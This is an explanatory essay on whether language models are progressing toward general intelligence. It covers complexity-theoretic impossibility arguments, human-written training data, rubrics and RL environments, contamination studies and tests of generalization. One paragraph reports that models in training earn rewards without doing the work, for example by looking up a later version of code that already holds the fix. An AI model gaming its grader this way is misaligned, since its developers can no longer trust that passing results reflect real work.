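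Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours a human might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe s. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice is human-like 5% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n). The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n.

According to the theorem, Dr. Ingenia's problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. An exponential such as 2ⁿ grows much faster than a power such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

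The proof works by showing that a fast solution to her problem would also solve a problem that is already known to be hard:

1. In the hard problem, someone gives you random strings of bits, each with the label 0 or 1. They promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to say which.
2. A 2022 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara shows that this is intractable, on standard assumptions in computer science.
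3. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia did have a fast learning method. You could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
4. You could run it several times and test the resulting programs on new strings. If one of them clearly beat chance, a short program that predicts every label would have to exist. If none did, you could conclude that there wasn't one.
5. You would then have solved the hard problem quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

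Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy" that may look human in casual use but will fail rigorous testing. They add that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because combining the pieces would have to be intractable too.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the third step. Dr. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the proof gives it arbitrary labelled strings. A method might do well on human behaviour and fail on those strings, which would not produce a contradiction. The proof requires a method that can learn from any source of data a computer can sample quickly. Some such sources use cryptographic functions designed to hide the pattern, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that.

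To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof now shows that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

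The theorem might be repairable if some human behaviour were unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, and one might argue that some of these are too complex to learn from their results. Guerzhoy replies that people usually do such work with pen and paper. Learning may be much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. Without them, the problem may be impossible for an uninteresting reason, as when someone has to predict a coded message without the key. A repaired proof would also have to account for prior assumptions, because a learner whose assumptions suit human behaviour may succeed where a blind search would fail.

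This objection seems to refute the proof but not its conclusion, and Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved the opposite either. Even a sound proof would have weaker implications for present systems than van Rooij and colleagues suggest. It would show how the required computation grows as situations become more complex, not that a particular system fails in the situations people meet. Writing is a kind of human behaviour, and language models predict the next word in a text far better than chance.

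Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that intelligence has to cope with open-ended environments in which the past is a poor statistical guide to the future. But people cope with such environments without being able to predict them exactly, so Landgrebe and Smith need to show that coping requires something brains can do and computers can't. They reject rising test scores as counterevidence, citing contamination, badly made tests and developers who optimize for the test.

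### The first-step fallacy

Even if every score were genuine, the scores might not show whether the method can reach general intelligence. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits this objection to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who raised it against optimistic AI researchers in the 1960s. Bar-Hillel said that early success is no basis for predicting eventual success, because a serious problem that nobody has noticed may lie ahead. The best-known version of the objection compares such predictions to the first monkey to climb a tree claiming to be making progress toward the moon.

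In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that machines already existed "that think, that learn and create", and predicted that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind (quoted by van Rooij and colleagues). He was talking about the General Problem Solver, a program that could solve logic puzzles. Programs of that kind never came close to the range he expected.

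The monkey is thirty metres closer to the moon, but it is wrong to think that more climbing will cover the rest of the distance. The fallacy therefore applies only to the claim that language models are on a path to general intelligence, not to the claims that they have new abilities or do work for which people used to write rules. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, went further and said that there is no reason to think AI is even possible. The fallacy doesn't support that, because a first step that doesn't guarantee success may still be in the right direction.

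Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, for example, rose only about 12 metres in 1926. A monkey climbing a tall tree can get higher than that, yet liquid-fuelled rockets later took people to the moon. Engineers had good reason to expect more from rockets because they knew that a rocket works in a vacuum and had an equation for how much fuel it needs to reach a given speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of general intelligence, so the evidence about whether AI is progressing towards it has to be less direct.

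A steady rise in test scores does not show that a method can reach general intelligence, because scores can rise steadily until the method reaches its limit. A system's success is more informative when critics had said in advance that its method could not do the task, because they chose the point where they expected it to fail. Marcus's claim about newly defined words set such a test, and GPT-3 passed it. Many critics now expect language models to get stuck on lasting learning from experience, for which GPT-5 scored zero.

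How a model succeeds also matters. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives several reasons why test scores can overestimate what a model can do. These include contamination, where the test questions appear in the training data, and what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, where a model has not seen the exact question but works out the answer from similar ones. Getting better at approximate retrieval may never lead to general intelligence, so the tests that matter most are those whose questions are not similar to any in the training data.

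If past improvements came from applying the same method with more data and computation, that is some reason to expect the next one to come the same way. But if people had to devise and build in something new each time, the record is mostly evidence of their inventiveness, and further progress depends on their thinking of something else.

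## How much of the system is still written by people

The views described so far differ on four factual questions: how much of a current model people still design by hand, whether the model generalizes from its training data or recalls it, how well it does on problems that weren't in the data, and how much data and experience it needs to learn. The first question affects the other three. If people prepare a model separately for each task, its success on those tasks partly reflects their preparation.

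People can put knowledge into a system by stating a rule, showing an example, rewarding a result, or making a design choice that affects everything the system learns. For a language model, the contributions look like this:

| Where people come in | What they supply | What kind of input it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Which sources to use, what to filter out | Design choice about examples |
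| Tokenizer | How to cut text into pieces | Design choice, plus a few rules |
| Architecture and training method | The form of the network, the loss | Design choice |
| Expert-written answers | Model solutions | Examples |
| Grading rubrics | Criteria for a good answer | Rewards, from rules for the grader |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Practice software, tasks, graders | Rewards |
| Behavioural principles | Statements of how to behave | Rules that become examples and rewards |
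| Tools and harness | Calculators, memory, instructions | Rules |

### Text, tokens and architecture

People still write a few literal rules into the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer began with the 256 possible bytes. A program found the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurred most often in a sample of text, made that pair a new token, and repeated this 50,000 times. A marker for the end of a document brought the total to 50,257 tokens. Frequencies in the text determined which tokens existed, but engineers picked the number and wrote a rule against joining letters to punctuation. Meta added a rule to the tokenizer for its early Llama models that splits every number into single digits, which amounts to a hint about arithmetic.

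The architecture is less task-specific. Engineers choose the number of layers in the network and how the calculation for one token uses earlier tokens, and the same design is used for French, law and chess.

The choice of training text is harder to classify. Anna Rogers, who works on language processing, argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) that it can come close to writing rules. Rogers points out that Sutton's warning about researchers' own knowledge does not cover knowledge that other people have put into the training data.

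Rogers gives the example of the "data ablation", in which developers train models on different mixtures of text, score them on benchmarks picked beforehand, and keep the mixture that scores best. Engineers of older language software wrote hundreds of patterns by hand, and she sees their successors collecting hundreds of examples of each pattern instead. This works for common patterns, because almost any large sample of text includes them. But language also has an enormous number of rare patterns, and developers don't know which ones they have missed, so they fix failures one at a time.

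The comparison works best when developers are aiming at a known test, and less well for most pretraining text. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from pages its developers had tried to remove, so they were hardly writing a pattern for it.

Rogers has a stronger case when she says that language models depend on text written by people. Synthetic text doesn't remove this dependence. She explains in her slides that generated examples can teach a model what a summary looks like but can't supply the facts that belong in it. She limits the argument to fields where human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to learn, so computer-checked mathematics is not a counterexample.

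### Answers, rubrics and practice worlds

After pretraining, people contribute in more specific ways. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a former marketing writer who took work with Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people on her project invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made it ideal. One such task took hours.

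People write ideal answers, which serve as examples, and lists of grading criteria called rubrics. Developers use rubrics to produce rewards for work that no program can check directly. A computer can test code by running it, but it can't test a financial analysis that way. Suppose a rubric for a legal memo gives 5 points for the right filing deadline, 3 for mentioning an exception that could extend it, and 2 for advising the client what to do next. A memo that misses only the exception earns 7 points out of 10, or a reward of 0.7.

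This rubric states what a good memo contains and leaves the model to work out how to write one. A rubric with a hundred criteria would leave much less to work out. Rubrics also bring back part of Feigenbaum's bottleneck, because experts have to explain what makes the job well done rather than just do it, as they would when writing a sample answer.

Reinforcement-learning environments go further and give the model somewhere to practise. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in the business for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. An environment consists of the actions open to the model and the software that determines their effects. A task adds an instruction and a grader. In a copy of Airbnb's website, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The grader checks the answer, so nobody has to show the model which buttons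 to click.

People do have to get the difficulty right. In a common training method, the model attempts the same task many times, and the effect of each attempt on the weights depends on

r − r̄

where r is the reward for that attempt and r̄ is the average for all of them. If 2 attempts out of 64 succeed, r̄ is about 0.03, so each success counts for +0.97 and each failure for −0.03. If all 64 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time.

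People also have to keep repairing the graders, because models find ways to earn the reward without doing the work, such as looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Sound graders are hard to write even for programming. A 2026 虎嗅网 article on the data business, *AI 数据公司凶猛*, reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, and that a check of 138 of the tasks found serious problems in 59.4%.

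A model can still learn strategies that its developers did not write. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that models trained on tasks with checkable answers "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

Written principles look most like old-fashioned rules. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write principles for good behaviour. A model uses these principles to criticize and rewrite its own answers and to judge which of two answers fits them better. The developers then train a model on the rewritten answers and the judgements. Unlike MYCIN's rules, which the program looked up and applied, these principles affect the model's weights only through examples and rewards, and the model may not follow them.

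The tools and harness are hand-written programs. When a model uses a calculator to multiply two numbers, the model decides to use the rules of multiplication, but people wrote them. The harness may also include written instructions for particular jobs, like the "skills" that Brockman says now make Astra perform worse.

### The size of the expert-data industry

Scale AI, long the best-known supplier of training data, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that develop foundation models. The Mercor figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarized in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

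Some of the work pays very well. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour in October. 虎嗅网 reports that buyers in China have moved from labels to tasks, environments and graders. A record of one user's actions in an application can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a record of a complete piece of work can cost about 10,000 yuan.

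Barber and Denain found that most tasks for an environment cost $200 to $2,000 each. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. That is much less than OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026, which was about $19 billion.

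Counting the people is harder. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Brendan Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, puts the number of experts in the company's network at more than five million. A great many of them must do little or no work for it, since 凤凰网 reports Mercor's own count of those working in a given week as about 30,000.

The payments are a better guide. Mercor pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue, or roughly $410 million in those six months. If they averaged $100 an hour (a guess), that would pay for about 4.1 million hours, or over 2,000 years of full-time work. Turing estimated that programming the imitation game by hand would take sixty people fifty years, or 3,000 years of work. At this rate, one supplier's contractors would do that much work in less than nine months. Unlike Turing's sixty people, they don't write the program, but machine learning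 still takes a lot of human labour.

### Expert systems again

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge calls paying specialists to produce training data "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Specialists now provide large numbers of worked examples instead of rules, and developers train a model to imitate the examples. Millidge concludes that systems that need so much help still lack the core of learning that an AGI must have. He thinks covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive.

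Millidge's main evidence is a comparison of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. The two models have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to data, because Qwen3 had more training data and that data was much closer to the abilities that people test.

Millidge admits he has no detailed evidence and proposes an experiment that would pair each of an old and a new model design with both old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Patel's website, describes a similar experiment on small models. Replacing 2019 text with 2025 text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 model design with the 2025 design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

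This supports Millidge on the importance of data, but not very strongly. If the two gains multiplied, changing both should have produced a 44-fold saving. The measured saving was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, so it isn't clear how much of it came from each. The largest models in the experiment also used only 10¹⁹ operations. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining to changes in method whose benefits grow with computing power, and such changes would have little effect at that size. And the experiment compared ways of collecting and filtering web pages, so it doesn't measure what the experts add.

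The analogy with expert systems also overlooks generalization. An if-then rule applies only when its conditions hold, whereas a model given a worked example has to infer the rule and may apply it to cases the expert never thought of. It may also infer the wrong rule, as Marcus's networks did with even numbers. So the old and new methods can use similar amounts of expert labour and still differ greatly in how widely their results apply.

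### Patel's dilemma

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* takes Millidge's point further. AI companies were buying environments to teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. Patel poses a dilemma for anyone who supports this and also expects AGI soon:

- If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, as people do, then building in these skills beforehand is pointless.
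- If they won't, then AGI is not near.

Patel considers the reply that it's more efficient to build in a skill once than to have every copy learn it. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company or even one day. A biologist he met had to judge whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will build a new training program for every such task, while a human assistant learns the task from a few corrections.

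In a later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he gives the economic argument more weight. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, but developers can spread the cost over billions of sessions. A skill that cost $10 million to build in would cost one cent per session if people used it in a billion sessions.

I think the first half of the dilemma fails, because even excellent learners can benefit from preparation. Medical students can learn on the job, and we still send them to medical school. A company that expects its models to learn on the job in two years may also want something to sell before then. So the spending on environments is only weak evidence that AI companies expect slow progress. The second half is sound if AGI means a system that can learn new tasks as people do, and the macrophages are a good example of what such a system would have to handle.

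Another reply is that building in many skills might produce the general ability to learn. A reader commenting on Patel's essay suggests that training in enough varied environments could teach models how to act, much as pretraining gave them common-sense knowledge. The resulting agent could enter an unfamiliar situation and work it out as it goes, keeping notes for itself. Similarly, GPT-3 learned to use newly invented words from text that wasn't collected to teach that skill.

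The evidence on this is thin. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Another wanted tasks that draw on common skills, which assumes that some transfer is possible. Foody, who sells teaching for models, says that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models become more capable. If demand grows because each new skill needs as much teaching as the last, that counts against the reply. But demand would also grow if skills were getting cheaper to teach and companies wanted many more of them.

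### What AlphaZero did without

DeepMind's game-playing programs show that a system can sometimes learn to play well without human examples. The original AlphaGo first learned to predict expert moves in about 30 million positions from human games. Its engineers also gave it features that Go players consider important, such as how many free points surround a group of stones. AlphaGo Zero, which beat the original, used no human games and almost none of these features, and AlphaZero needed no human games for chess or shogi either.

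This was possible because the rules of Go completely define the environment. A program can use them to find the legal moves in any position and the winner at the end, so practice games need no human labour and are always scored correctly. Self-play also keeps the difficulty matched to the program's ability, because a program wins about half its games against a copy of itself and so always has both successes and failures to learn from. Rogers similarly says that game data is free to generate, while someone has to write a text. Mathematics with a proof checker is fairly close to Go in this respect, but law is not, because what counts as a good legal argument depends on what people have decided and written.

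AlphaZero still relied on plenty of human design. People wrote the search procedure, designed the network and programmed the rules of each game, including castling in chess. A language model, by contrast, depends on an enormous number of human examples, but a user can explain a new game to it in a paragraph.

Models therefore learn without hand-written rules in the sense that nobody writes the steps for translating a sentence or drafting a memo. Training finds weights that produce those steps. The tokenizer, graders and tools still contain hand-written rules, and training still relies on human knowledge and work on particular tasks. Learning the steps for a task without having them written by hand is enough for Samuel's aim. Whether models are also becoming better learners depends on how much expert work each further skill takes, and whether that amount falls from one model to the next.

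## Controlled tests of generalization and recall

A model can get a high test score by using a general method or by recalling stored answers. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by looking for signs that a model has already seen the questions, by changing familiar tasks so that a remembered answer is wrong, and by creating the training data themselves so that they know what it contains.

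### Questions a model may have seen before

If a model's developers publish its training data, researchers can search it for contamination, which means test questions or near copies of them. Otherwise they need indirect evidence. For instance, a model that has memorized a passage tends to give the passage's exact continuation an unusually high probability.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three indirect methods on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

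Reddy M and Karmakar began by searching the web for 513 of the questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results along with the correct answer, and 13.8% of the questions met this test. These questions were available online, but the search can't show that any particular model trained on them. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination added about 4 percentage points to the models' scores. They calculated this figure, rather than measuring it, by multiplying typical accuracy by the contaminated share and by a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04), so the result depends heavily on that factor.

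Next they had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other questions both as paraphrases and as "indirect" versions, which described things without naming them. The models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. We would expect this if the models partly relied on familiar wording, but an indirect question can also be harder. If it mentions "the 1919 agreement that formally ended the war with Germany", you first have to work out that it means the Treaty of Versailles. GPT-4o did 9 points better on the paraphrases, which it had written. The size of the drop is also uncertain, since the paper gives an average of 7.0 points when it breaks the results down by model and 11.5 when it breaks them down by subject.

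Reddy M and Karmakar report that law and ethics had the largest drops, 19.8 points each, and say this matches the contamination they found online. The match is weak, partly because each subject had about 17 questions, so a drop of that size is three or four questions per model. For ethics, they compare a drop on questions about moral scenarios with contamination in philosophy and moral disputes, which are separate subjects in the exam.

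The third method hides part of a question and asks the model to restore it. In one version, the model sees the question and the correct answer and has to supply a missing wrong answer. Knowing the subject isn't enough to work out which wrong answers an examiner chose, so an exact match suggests that the model has seen the question. The models produced an exact match 14.2% of the time on average. They got at least half of the words 45.8% of the time, and when the researchers hid a long word in the question instead, the models restored it 47.4% of the time. Reddy M and Karmakar counted either getting at least half of the words or restoring the long word as a sign of memorization, and flagged 72.5% of the questions.

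That figure surely overstates how many questions the models had memorized. The study compares the models with someone picking words at random, but a good reader can often fill a gap in a question she has never seen. She can sometimes guess a hidden wrong answer too. If the visible options are "I only", "II only" and "both I and II", the hidden one is probably "neither I nor II". Running the same test on questions written after the models' training would show how much was guesswork, but the study did not do this.

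DeepSeek-R1's results are also odd. It got at least half the words of a hidden option 76.6% of the time, more than any other model, but never restored an option or a word exactly. It also answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Reddy M and Karmakar think the model had stored the ideas behind the questions without their wording. A fault in how their software read the model's answers seems at least as likely.

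New questions are a better check on whether contamination raises scores. Reddy M and Karmakar cite MMLU-CF, a version of the MMLU exam rebuilt to exclude contaminated questions, on which models score lower and rank in a different order. The drop in scores gives the exact size of the effect only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

### Familiar tasks with something changed

A model can also rely on recall when nobody has leaked the questions, because it has met so many others like them. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested for this by taking eleven familiar tasks and changing a rule in each. One of their problems is

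27 + 62

In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, the only digits are 0 to 8, and you carry when a column reaches nine. The right-hand column is 7 + 2, which is nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, also nine, so you do the same, and the answer is 100. (In ordinary numbers, this sum is 25 + 56 = 81, and 81 is written as 100 in base nine.) A model that has learned column addition only has to carry at nine instead of ten, but one that repeats what it has seen in ordinary text will give 89, which isn't a base-nine number because it contains a 9.

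GPT-4 got more than 95% of such sums right in base ten but less than 20% in base nine, according to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*. Other tasks included running code in a version of Python that counts positions from 1 instead of 0. The researchers separately checked whether the models understood each changed rule, and GPT-4 usually did. *Reasoning or Reciting?* reports that the models did substantially worse on the changed tasks even when told to reason step by step, though mostly still better than chance.

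People are slower in base nine too, so a model that does worse there may still have learned some method. But someone who understands carrying should get most of these sums right with a pencil and enough time. GPT-4 seems to have learned a method closely tied to base ten. These results are for models from 2023, including GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, so we can't tell from them how current models would do.

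*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, made a much smaller change. It turned each of 100 word problems from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school mathematics, into a template with 50 variants that changed the names and numbers but kept the method of solution. For example, "Maya buys 4 packs of 6 pencils and gives 5 away" might become "Omar buys 7 packs of 12 stickers and gives 15 away". Both take one multiplication and one subtraction, and the answers are 19 and 69. The 25 models tested generally did worse on the variants, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models lacked genuine reasoning.

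*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment on 20 of the original models. Using a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty among the 100 problems, the researchers found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals. Once the researchers accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. They found only two models for which reliance on learned patterns seemed the best explanation.

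This undermines the original conclusion, but it doesn't show that the other models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, a study can easily miss a real drop of a few points. Długosz and colleagues also tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion weights, and none of the newer ones.

Later studies have found smaller but persistent drops, or drops of uncertain size:

- *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that every one of the newer models it tried on the altered problems lost accuracy.
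- *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two methods in which the model writes and runs code, using 1,000 of the problems. Step-by-step reasoning had the smallest drop, but the differences were not statistically significant.
- Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, corrected and translated the templates into 15 languages and tested newer open models, such as Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Over 705 combinations of model and language, accuracy was 3.14 points lower on the variants. In English it was 1.7 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.6 to a loss of 4.0.

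Changing names and numbers therefore lowers the scores of newer open models only slightly in English, and perhaps not at all. How much the drop has shrunk since 2024 is harder to say, because the models and templates differ. In the study by Enevoldsen and colleagues, better models did not lose fewer points than weaker ones.

Memorized questions alone also don't easily explain the results by language. GSM8K is in English, so if models remembered its wording, we would expect the largest drop in English. Instead, English had the smallest drop and Russian the largest, at 5.5 points. The models may have recognized translated problems, but awkward sentences or harder numbers in the variants could also explain the drops.

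We can learn little from these results about the strongest closed models, for which such problems are now very easy. Enevoldsen and colleagues used one of these models, Claude Opus 4.8, to help find faulty templates. They had it attempt 20 versions of each problem, then reviewed by hand every template on which it made a mistake.

### Models trained on known data

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data most large models were trained on, so a test of a finished model always leaves some doubt about whether the training data included the test material. Researchers can remove much of this doubt by training small models on data built for the purpose.

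*Internalized Experience* (Long, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model learns a rule better from many different cases or from more practice on a few. The researchers trained a model with half a billion weights on records of actions and their results. Some records came from Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which an arm stacks blocks and can't pick up a block that has another on top. Others came from invented worlds and computer programs. They then tested the model on new cases that followed the same rules.

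The experiments varied the number of sources, such as separate puzzles or programs, from 50 to 1,600. The number of training steps stayed the same, so each source appeared less often in training when there were more sources.

| What the model had to work out | Accuracy with 50 sources | Accuracy with 1,600 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions are possible in an invented world | 39.0% | 61.8% |
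| What an action does in an invented world | 20.8% | 46.3% |
| What a program outputs | 19.2% | 28.6% |
| What a program outputs, given the order in which its lines run | 18.0% | 37.0% |

Broader data also helped in 12 of 13 planning puzzles. This is good evidence that variety improves performance on new cases even without more training. It is weaker evidence that the model learned the rules, because Chollet's similarity table would also improve as entries were added.

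Another result from Long and colleagues suggests that the rules were only partly learned. They trained one model only on sequences of 16 actions, and another on a mixture of 1, 4, 8 and 16. The two models predicted the final state after 16 actions almost equally well. A single action should be the easiest case for anyone who knows what each action does, but there the model trained only on long sequences did 59.4 points worse than the other.

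*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested whether models could produce forms of solution they had not practised. The models played Countdown, a puzzle in which you combine given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 4, 3, 2 and 2 and the target is 16, one answer is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Replacing the numbers with letters gives the pattern A × B × C + D, and puzzles with three or four numbers have 114 such patterns. The models had 1.5 to 7 billion weights and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a small reward for a properly formatted answer and a much larger one for a correct answer.

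In one experiment, the researchers removed every puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C, along with 14 related patterns, from the training data. The model then had 1,024 attempts at each new puzzle that required one of these patterns. It correctly used A ÷ B + C 127 times in about 10,000 attempts before training and 5,631 times afterwards. Progress was uneven, and for (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D the count rose only from 0 to 21.

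In another experiment, the models practised a random half of the patterns, and more than 95% of all patterns then appeared in their answers. That figure includes the practised half, which slightly inflates the result. For the smallest model, 4% of the patterns never appeared and another 4% were always wrong. Even if all of these were in the unpractised half, the model used about 84% of that half correctly at least once. It solved four-number puzzles in 68% of attempts, compared with 82% for a model that had practised every pattern.

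A table of stored answers could not do this, since the model had to build expressions of a kind it had never been rewarded for. But in the first experiment, the original model could already write all 15 of the removed patterns. It rarely used them on the right puzzles, and training mostly taught it when to use them. All the patterns are also made from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so Park and colleagues show that a model can recombine familiar operations, but not that it can learn or invent a new one.

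### When a model can know more than its sources

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found three ways a model trained on human writing can surpass the people who wrote it, which critics sometimes say is impossible. They invented a large collection of facts about fictional people and places, and had simulated experts write about them. Because the facts were fictional, they could not have appeared in the models' earlier training.

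A model can answer more accurately than the experts it learned from by combining their answers, much like a vote. In one test, each of 100 experts knew a fifth of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest, yet the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 were scattered over many wrong ones. This works only if the model chooses the answer it finds most probable. If it picks answers in proportion to their probabilities, it does about as well as a single expert. Voting also fails when the experts share a misconception.

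A model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if the average over test questions of

(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)

is positive. Here rₐ is how good a's answer to a question is, and gₐ is the share of the training text on that question that a wrote. Suppose a lawyer is right about a point of law 90% of the time and a cook 40%, and that the lawyer wrote 80% of the text about it. The product is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If the cook had written 80%, it would be −0.3. In their experiments, a model reached near-perfect accuracy from experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough of them and they kept mainly to their own subjects.

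In these two ways, a model can hold more knowledge than anyone who taught it, but somebody must already have written the answer down. The third way, combining separate facts, does not require this. For example, one expert might know who founded an institute and another where that founder was born, while nobody knows both. A model with a billion weights recalled nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of such combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common birthplace. It needed 80,000 worked combinations to reach 34%, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples.

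Varying the wording of the individual facts raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, here the founder's name, raised it to over 60%. Each step then requires a fact that someone has written down. So how a model works through a question can matter more than adding variety to its data.

### Variety, practice and size

Together these experiments support the idea that varied data can produce methods that carry over to new cases and new combinations, but not the stronger idea that enough variety produces a general ability to learn anything. The base-nine results show how narrow a learned method can be, and none of the experiments with known data tested whether a model could master an entirely new operation.

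The studies also seem to conflict on whether variety helps. When Long and colleagues increased the number of kinds of action from 5 to 20, with the same amount of training, accuracy at predicting the result fell from 98.7% to 47.7%, even on questions about the original five. In the Countdown study, more patterns helped: only one of three training runs succeeded with 30% of the patterns, but all three succeeded with 50%. A likely reason is that each new kind of action adds a rule to learn, whereas a new Countdown pattern gives more practice with the same four operations. If so, broad data helps most when its tasks have parts in common, and adding unrelated tasks may require more training or a larger model.

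Reinforcement learning, rather than broad data, may explain some of this success. Park and colleagues also trained a model to imitate correct answers to the same puzzles. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, it solved 33% of those with five numbers, while the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 68%. Neither model had trained on puzzles of that length. However, the imitating model saw only finished answers, so examples that showed the working might have narrowed the gap.

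Small models are an imperfect guide to large ones. Long and colleagues repeated some of their tests on models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Broader data helped in all 16 comparisons, and adding more kinds of action did less harm than in the smallest model. But Abreu and colleagues found in early trials that a larger model was not much better at combining facts, so we can't assume that size will fix every weakness.

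We can probably learn more from a small model's successes than from its failures. If a model with 1.5 billion weights can recombine operations in ways it was never trained on, a much larger one with suitable training very likely can too. When a small model fails, it may simply have lacked capacity or training. However, a larger model can also store more answers, so it has less need to learn the method behind them.

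## Performance on problems the training data did not contain

Training a large model from scratch is too expensive for most controlled experiments, but we can still test a finished model on problems whose answers it can't have stored. We can invent puzzles and keep them secret, or pose questions that nobody has answered yet, such as open problems in mathematics. AI systems made large gains on both kinds of problem in 2026.

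### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet published the first ARC test in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.) Each task consists of a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. *BDH-CQ* (2026) illustrates this with a task in which the first grid contains two panels with a grey column between them. Here is one pair, where B is a blue cell, G grey, R red and a dot black:

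```
B . . G . B .        . . .
. B . G B B B   →    . R .
B . . G . . .        . . .
```

The rule is to colour a cell red if it is blue in both panels. This pair alone also fits "colour the middle cell red", so the test-taker needs the other pairs to rule that out.

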